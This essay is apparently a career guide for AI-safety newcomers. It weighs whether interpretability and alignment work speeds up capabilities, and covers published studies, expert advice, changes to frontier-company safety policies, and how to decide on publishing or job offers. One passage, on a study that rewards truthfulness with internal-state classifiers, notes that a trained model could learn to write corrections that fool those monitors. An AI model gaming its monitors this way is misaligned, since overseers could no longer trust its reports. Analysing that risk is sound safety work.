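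#### How it could speed up capabilities

The worry arises because people can improve a system more easily once they understand it, which is also what supporters hope for. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, thinks better tools could let developers design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Lucius, a contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, wants to understand models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He thinks this much insight could also make models massively more capable, and that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will help safety more than capabilities.

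There is also a commercial route. Amodei points out that companies can't use opaque models for some decisions that the law requires them to explain. If interpretability solved that problem, companies could sell AI for more purposes without making it more intelligent. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), by authors who are concerned about the field, also notes that people find it harder to use and improve models they don't understand.

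Hobbhahn and Chan answer that most capability advances have come from trial and error and high-level ideas, not from a detailed understanding of networks. Stephen Casper, another contributor, adds that making models easier to interpret often makes them perform worse. But Hobbhahn and Chan don't find the lack of past harm very reassuring, because the tools may not have been good enough yet to help anyone. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that this could change as models become more expensive, because costlier trial and error will lead companies to look elsewhere for ideas.

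Some of the arguments apply to nearly all alignment research, so they don't help a newcomer distinguish between projects. One commenter on Soares's essay held that effective alignment research is powerful capabilities research almost by definition, which would count against nearly all good alignment work. A commenter on the publishing debate held that side effects probably don't matter once a researcher has decided not to aim at capabilities, which would excuse the same work. Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal does distinguish between projects. They would publish most work widely, but would show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people first.

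Two commenters nearly tested their disagreement with a bet. One argued that a company racing to build AGI would want to hire Olah, because his writing helps people become better engineers. The other doubted it, and offered an even bet that good engineers wouldn't put any of Olah's interpretability work among the ten best things to read. The first would bet only at 2:1 in his own favour, which implies he put the chance of Olah making the list between a third and a half. The doubter put it at about a fifth. Both therefore thought Olah probably wouldn't make the list, which wasn't clear from their argument.

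#### How much it has done so far

One defender of open publication said he would prefer a future in which, after five years, interpretability might have brought capabilities forward by six months but everyone had good tools for looking inside their models. At C = 10, the tools would have to be worth 60 months of safety research to offset those six months, doubling what the field could otherwise do in those five years. That is a large gain to expect from a set of tools, though the six months was only an illustration.

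Evidence about the real size has begun to appear. Potts lists several past improvements that came from interpretability, including new kinds of language model that researchers designed after discovering induction heads, parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. Two newer studies used a model's internal workings to choose training data:

- Hua, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionInfluence*, took a small model and switched off the 5% of its attention heads that were best at retrieving information. They then picked out the texts that the model became much worse at predicting, and gave a larger model extra training on them.
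- Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, looked for internal features that were active when a model did mathematics, and kept those that improved its answers when amplified. They then trained models on the half of the data that activated these features most.

The table shows the average score of Hua and colleagues' model on a broad set of tests, and the competition mathematics scores of Shi and colleagues' three models.

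| Model | Ordinary training | With selected data |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, average of all tests | 44.5 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, mathematics | 32.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.8 | 61.1 |

The 17.4% gain that Shi and colleagues advertise is a 5.6-point rise in their weakest model. Their strongest model gained 0.3 points, or one or two problems on a test of 500, although it used only half the training data. In the other study, coding scores rose by 3.5 points, but scores on one test of common sense fell by more than two. These capability gains are real but small, and none of the models was anywhere near the frontier.

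A third study shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capabilities. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect probable false claims from a model's internal state. They used similar classifiers to reward the model for withdrawing or correcting such claims. With the monitor running, the model made 58% fewer false claims, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, and the rest came from corrections it made when the monitor flagged a claim. The method was about 90 times cheaper than having a larger model check each correction.

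A more truthful model is safer and easier to sell. Nanda predicted in 2023 that using interpretability to steer training would help both alignment and capabilities. He also wondered whether it might break the interpretability tools and make failures harder to notice. Prasad and colleagues reduced that risk by reading the training rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, though the model being trained could still learn to write corrections that fool the classifiers.

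#### What the newcomer should conclude

Interpretability research now sometimes improves capabilities, so Soares was right that there is a tradeoff. But the published gains are still far too small to make the whole area reckless. If A is 10% and C is 10, the harm outweighs the benefit only if B is above 1, meaning that interpretability researchers speed up capabilities more than they would if they were trying to. Nothing in these studies suggests that they do.

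That conclusion is less secure if C is now nearer 100, because the threshold for B then falls from 1 to 0.1. Christiano's formula also assumes that interpretability is as useful as other safety research, and Potts's admission is a reason to doubt this assumption. If interpretability is half as useful, the thresholds fall to 0.5 and 0.05. Companies may also have found larger improvements that they haven't published.

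The newcomer can reasonably conclude that most interpretability research is worth doing and publishing, and that the worry about helping capabilities research is out of proportion for a beginner. But a new way to choose training data for large models would help capabilities researchers directly. Nanda and Soares would both want her to think before publishing it. She should become more worried about the area as a whole if a frontier company credited interpretability with a large saving, such as halving the cost of training. She should become less enthusiastic if several more years passed without a clear safety success.

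### When to defer

Goldman assumes that something, such as time or cost, stops the novice from becoming an expert before she needs an answer. A newcomer choosing a research area has a few months and can learn a lot about a narrow question. She can't become an expert on everything in the dispute, so she has to decide which parts to leave to others.

A newcomer can reasonably defer to experts on questions where they get regular feedback. People who train models find out within days or weeks whether a trick saves computing power, so she should believe them about a method's direct effect on capabilities, preferably after asking some who don't work on that method. She could ask safety researchers from a different area whether the method makes models safer. Goldman adds that once she has found an expert who is reliable on questions she can check, she can ask that person whom else to trust. In a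 small field this may lead her back to the same circle of friends, so she should start with more than one such expert.

The newcomer has more reason to think for herself on questions where experts get no feedback. No one has seen how a month's delay affects the arrival of AGI, so long experience in the field gives an expert less of an advantage on C. Part of C is also an ethical judgement about imposing risks on other people, which technical skill doesn't qualify anyone to make for her. She also needn't defer to anyone, however senior, whose figures fail a simple check.

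A newcomer can act on a different estimate from her own. After a month's reading, she might think a project has a 70% chance of doing more good than harm, while four more experienced people who reached their views separately put it at 40%. She should probably act on a figure much closer to 40%, but she should still tell them that her own reading suggests 70%, and why. If she reports only the adjusted figure, the next newcomer may count it as a fifth independent opinion when it is mostly based on the other four.

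## What should a newcomer do while the dispute is unresolved?

A newcomer has to accept or turn down job offers long before anyone measures how much mixed research speeds up AI. Experts disagree about whether to take a job that also advances AI, but they agree more often about how to do such a job without causing harm.

### What eleven experts advised

The eleven anonymous answers that 80,000 Hours collected are now dated. Ten appeared in October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT, and *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* (2022) sorted those ten by conclusion. The table adds the eleventh, which also amounts to "it depends".

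| Should people worried about AI take jobs that advance it? | Answers | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly yes | 2 | One more person adds little to a well-funded field but can gain skills and influence |
| It depends | 5 | Some capabilities work is much more dangerous than the rest, and some overlaps with safety |
| Mostly or strongly no | 4 | Capabilities progress uses up the time that alignment research needs |

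The reasons respondents gave are more useful than the counts. The counts are weak evidence of expert opinion in general, because 80,000 Hours deliberately asked people with a range of views and half of them didn't reply.

One of the favourable experts estimated a single person's influence. About 6,000 authors attended the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1/6,000. If they all contributed equally to AI progress, each would bring advanced AI forward by about 88 minutes a year. An opponent replied, in effect, that they don't contribute equally, because a few top researchers and engineers account for a lot of the progress. This opponent thinks a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps in two ways, by slowing capabilities and speeding up safety. Christiano's figures lead to nearly the same conclusion, since with A at 10% and C at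 10, a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

Another opponent argued that waiting for AGI could leave too little time. Suppose humanity would last five years after inventing AGI, and that some alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or ten years with one. Researchers would then have to start at least ten years before AGI arrives, to solve half the problem beforehand and the other half in the five years after. If AGI came after only nine years of work, 55% of the problem would be left, which would take five and a half years, six months more than they would have.

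The experts in the middle mostly attached conditions to their answers. One listed six effects of taking such a job or speeding up AI, three good, two bad and one unclear, and advised people not to be confident either way. Another would probably have answered differently if convinced that a month of capabilities progress does much more harm than a month of alignment progress does good (this comparison is Christiano's C).

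The expert who stressed good faith between companies said a capabilities job at a large company is worthwhile if the employee, without deceiving anyone, lowers by 1% the company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it after building transformative AI first. The expert added that a change of 0.1% may be too small and 10% is more than enough. An employee probably couldn't tell these changes apart. The expert partly recognised this problem and advised people who can't judge such social effects to stay out of capabilities research.

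### Where the opponents agree

Experts on both sides thought the actual work matters more than its label. One in the middle said that whether a project looks like "capabilities" work at first glance reveals little about whether it is good or bad, and worried most about work that makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. One of the strongest opponents told people to look at the team as well as the company, since some criticised companies have good alignment teams and some companies that talk a lot about safety have large capabilities teams. An expert who favoured junior jobs at AI companies warned against senior jobs in fundraising or publicity, which can speed up AI a lot and teach few skills useful for safety research.

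The main dissenters distrust such fine distinctions. The opponent whose argument was about time thinks few researchers can tell which capabilities advances alignment needs, so "don't advance capabilities" is a safer rule. Another warned against "paper-thin excuses" about how a project might one day help alignment. Both have a point about researchers who want to keep a job they enjoy. But to follow the rule, a newcomer choosing among alignment jobs still has to decide what counts as advancing capabilities.

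Several experts also thought it worse to publish a capabilities advance than to keep it private. Two of the opponents put this most strongly, and one of them would allow capabilities research by a careful team that really kept its results secret. The expert who stressed good faith thought that an employee with an insight that would bring AGI six months closer should probably not even tell their employer.

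Secrecy has its own problems. The opponent who would allow secret research expects most teams that promise secrecy to publish enough clues for others to follow. Another expert called such precautions brittle and noted that they can also reduce the research's benefit to alignment. In a later exchange, one commenter wanted researchers to withhold even safety results from frontier companies, and another replied that safety research matters only if those companies use it. That is a strong objection to withholding safety methods, but a much weaker one to withholding a trick that only makes training cheaper.

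The warning about workplaces came from experts who were otherwise fairly open to these jobs. One had noticed that people at capabilities companies tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be easy, and blamed this largely on motivated reasoning and conformity. Another could imagine someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends there, and ending up unworried about AI without hearing an argument that would have convinced them beforehand. None of the eleven experts denied this, but one who favoured these jobs also expected worried employees to change their companies' norms.

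### How the advice has changed

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about frontier companies. In June 2023, it wrote in *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* that "many roles" there had high potential to reduce risks. By August 2024, it had changed this to "some roles" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024), though its overall recommendation was still "it's complicated".

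They revised the article because events had made them more concerned. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, and he had returned after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff had then resigned, reportedly in part because their team never got the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly promised. OpenAI had also used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and stopped only after a public outcry.

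The revised article recommends jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risks, such as alignment research or protecting model weights from theft. It advises against most other jobs at these companies, including sales and human resources, unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company succeed. Its rule of thumb is that people shouldn't take work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI.

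80,000 Hours and Koehler also reject the common excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the job is harmful, that person would do more harm than a replacement. High salaries suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case one more good applicant means more work gets done. People who believe a job is harmful also have an ordinary moral reason to refuse it, even if the harm would happen without them.

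Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised the earlier guidelines as "very wrong" on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He objects to worried people building more capable models at OpenAI or DeepMind to learn skills or gain influence, but not to real safety work at a company the applicant has checked. He estimates that only a few hundred, or perhaps a few thousand, people directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways. If there are 1,000, each brings advanced AI forward by nearly nine hours a year, six times the estimate based on conference authors. The rule of thumb in the revised article brings 80,000 Hours closer to his position, although it still allows exceptions.

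80,000 Hours has changed its job board more than its article. In early 2024, one of its analysts defended listing non-safety jobs at AI companies, arguing that they could be the best career step for some readers. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* then argued that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve free help with recruitment, and that Anthropic might not deserve it either. The board's manager kept OpenAI but limited its listings to security and direct safety work. By November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed only safety, policy and security roles at the three biggest companies, with 39 at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

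That is a sensible compromise, but a job title doesn't guarantee what the work will be. A commenter on the 2024 article noted that a "safety team" can still do work that advances capabilities, and advised applicants to check the specific project. Neel Nanda thought applicants should compare how much a project advances capabilities with how much it advances safety, since safer models are often more useful too.

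In 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager calls it "quite plausible" that transformative AI will arrive within five years. The board no longer lists mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change, but it still lists junior ones because people can learn skills in them that they could later use in work on AI. But if AI transforms the world in five years, someone who trains for two years will have only three left to use those skills.

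### Check what the employer promises now

80,000 Hours and Koehler credited Anthropic with setting an example by publishing its responsible scaling policy in 2023, which tied its development of stronger models to safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

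One argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while a less careful rival was close behind, the rival would take the lead and the world might be no safer. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, and that is when the new policy no longer commits Anthropic to stop. The company did pause some of its riskier training in summer 2026, so a company without a firm pledge may still stop for a while, but a newcomer can't count on it.

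Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of the old pledge would have been working under a different policy two years later. Applicants should therefore read the current version of a company's policy rather than rely on an old review or a friend's impression from two years ago. They should also check what has changed since the last version and who can waive the policy. The 80,000 Hours article has had no substantial update since August 2024, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's change.

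80,000 Hours and Koehler advise applicants to look for costly signs of commitment, such as large spending on safety, and to discount some of what employees tell them. Most employees are honest, but they work at the company partly because they believe in it. OpenAI did not keep its promise of computing power for its safety team, so applicants could ask interviewers whether their safety team got what the company promised it last year. Applicants should also ask to see anything they would have to sign when they leave.

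### How to keep your own judgement

The newcomer can't prevent a workplace from influencing her, but she can make the influence easier to notice. Before her first day, she could write down how much she thinks her project will speed up capabilities, what it should achieve for safety within a year, and what would make her resign. A friend outside the company could keep a copy and review it with her every six months. A changed estimate isn't proof of bias, since colleagues sometimes have good arguments, but she should be able to name the evidence that changed it.

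Most of the published advice is about friends and money:

- Keep friends who don't work at the company and who still worry about AI. 80000_Hours and Koehler warn against a life in which the only people you talk to depend on the company's success for their income.
- Spend time elsewhere. The expert who had noticed colleagues becoming optimistic was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers who work both inside and outside AI companies during their careers.
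- Stay able to quit. Pay at these companies often rewards people for staying, and some stay longer than they think they should. Someone who spends only what a nonprofit would pay her can leave more easily.
- Watch for changes to the job. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles instead.

Speaking up at work can be hard. One of the eleven experts recommended spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well and the rest on questioning what the company is doing, because colleagues take criticism more seriously from a strong performer. Two commenters on the 2024 article described what happened when they spoke up. One was 23 when a manager at News Corporation started bullying him. He discovered that she was fudging financial figures and went to HR, and the company fired her after many colleagues came forward about the bullying.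 He quit as soon as the investigation ended, and called the episode the hardest thing he had ever done. The other had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute, then had several intimidating meetings over trivial comments and said less in later disputes. 80000_Hours and Koehler also think that hoping to change a company's culture shouldn't be a major reason to join it.

### Don't decide alone to release something risky

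Later in the job, she may have to decide whether to publish a result that could speed up AI. That exposes her to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The 2016 paper that named the problem, by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

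Suppose again that ten researchers have each found the same training trick, and that their judgments of its value have random errors, as in the self-selection model. The table compares ways of deciding whether to publish a harmful trick (true value −0.5) and a good one (true value +0.5). It assumes the researchers' errors are independent.

| Who decides | Harmful trick comes out | Good trick comes out |
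|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 98% | Almost 100% |
| Anyone may veto | Almost 0% | 2% |
| At least six of ten must agree | 5% | 83% |
| They average their estimates and publish if the result is above zero | 6% | 94% |
| Each decides alone, but publishes only if their estimate is above 2.07 | 5% | 45% |

A veto prevents the release of the harmful trick but almost always blocks the good one too. In the last row, each researcher decides alone and makes up for the curse by demanding a much higher estimate before she publishes. If all ten do this, they release the harmful trick as rarely as a vote would, but they also lose the good trick more than half the time. Averaging works better because many of the errors cancel out, so it is worth asking other people even if the newcomer is willing to be very careful.

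If all ten people made exactly the same error, the group would release the harmful trick 31% of the time whether it voted or averaged, the same as one person deciding alone. The newcomer should therefore ask people from different organisations and schools of thought, and get each person's answer before they hear the others'.

### A funder that asked first

In 2023 Open Philanthropy wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models could do in the real world. The officer in charge expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, since good measurements could reveal commercial uses or help developers improve their models. She thought the good would outweigh the harm, because the measurements would also show people how fast AI was advancing and make it possible to require precautions once models reached certain abilities. To check that she wasn't falling for the unilateralist's curse, she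 surveyed 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI.

Of the 30 who answered, 25 thought the funding would be positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. The funding went ahead. The question wasn't easy, though, and 11 of the 30 said that their first instinct was to feel torn. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but said it depended on what the money paid for. He would have disliked a $5 million training run on game environments, but thought that projects costing less than about $1 million were probably good. Nate Soares, one of the four who had no idea, feared that tests would give people a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do once a test showed that models were dangerous.

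The survey had some of the protections recommended in the table. The officer tried to include academics, company staff, policy people and MIRI. She also asked how much each person was deferring to others, and 25 of the 30 rated their own independence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A commenter objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. The officer had a lot of influence over funding in the field and had chosen the respondents herself. Her request began "I want to launch", and the answers weren't anonymous to her, so people who hoped for a grant one day had a reason to be agreeable.

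The missing answers matter less than this pressure. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been against the idea, 25 of 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. But in that case, if just two of the 25 had answered insincerely, there would have been no real majority. The survey is good evidence that few of the people asked were strongly opposed, and weaker evidence that 25 were really in favour.

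A newcomer can copy the method on a small scale and avoid its main flaw. She could ask a colleague to describe the project to five or six people without naming her or saying what she wants to do, and to collect their answers privately.

### Choosing between two first jobs

Suppose the newcomer has two job offers. A frontier company wants her on its alignment team, where she would mostly train its assistant to follow instructions more reliably. A nonprofit wants her to test models for dangerous abilities. The figures below are made up, except for Christiano's A of 10% and C of 10, but they show which of her beliefs affect her choice.

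One unit is the good that an average safety researcher does in a year. At the company, with better models and colleagues, she would do one unit of good a year. But she thinks the work would speed up capabilities as much as an ordinary capabilities job, so B is 1 and the harm cancels out the good. At the nonprofit she would do only 0.6 units of good a year, but B is 0.1, so the harm is 0.06 units and the net good is 0.54.

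She plans to spend two years in her first job and then move to safety research, where B is 0.1. The company would teach her more, so she would do 1.5 units of good a year afterwards, compared with 1.2 after the nonprofit. Subtracting 10% for harm leaves 1.35 and 1.08. Suppose transformative AI arrives in five years and her research stops mattering then. The company path is worth 3 × 1.35 ≈ 4.1 units. The nonprofit path, which includes 0.54 units a year from the first job, is worth 2 × 0.54 + 3 × 1.08 ≈ 4.3.

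The two paths are almost equal if she is certain to leave the company. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she likes the job, or the salary, and stays. If she stays, her work continues to do as much harm as good and adds nothing on balance, so the expected value of the company path falls to 0.7 × 4.05 = 2.8 units. On these figures she should choose the nonprofit. The table shows what would change this choice.

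| What she believes | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in 5 years, 30% chance she stays at the company | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| AI arrives in 15 years, 30% chance she stays | 12.3 | 15.1 |
| AI arrives in 15 years, certain to leave after two | 17.6 | 15.1 |
| As in the first row, but the company job has a B of 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| As in the first row, but C is 100 | −30 | 0 |

Longer timelines make the company's training more valuable, but only if she leaves. With 15 years to go, the company path is better if the chance that she stays is below about 14%. Most people would struggle to be that sure they would leave, which is a good reason to have the outside friends and the savings in place before accepting.

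A change in the job itself could reverse the choice more easily. If the company let her test safeguards instead, with a B of 0.1, she should accept, even if there were a 30% chance that she would later drift into the original kind of work. So before comparing the two employers further, she should ask the company exactly what she would do in her first year and whether it would put that in writing.

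In the last row, where C is 100, the company job does ten times as much harm as good, and the nonprofit job only breaks even. If she believes C is that high, she should turn down both and look for work that hardly speeds up AI, such as theory or policy.
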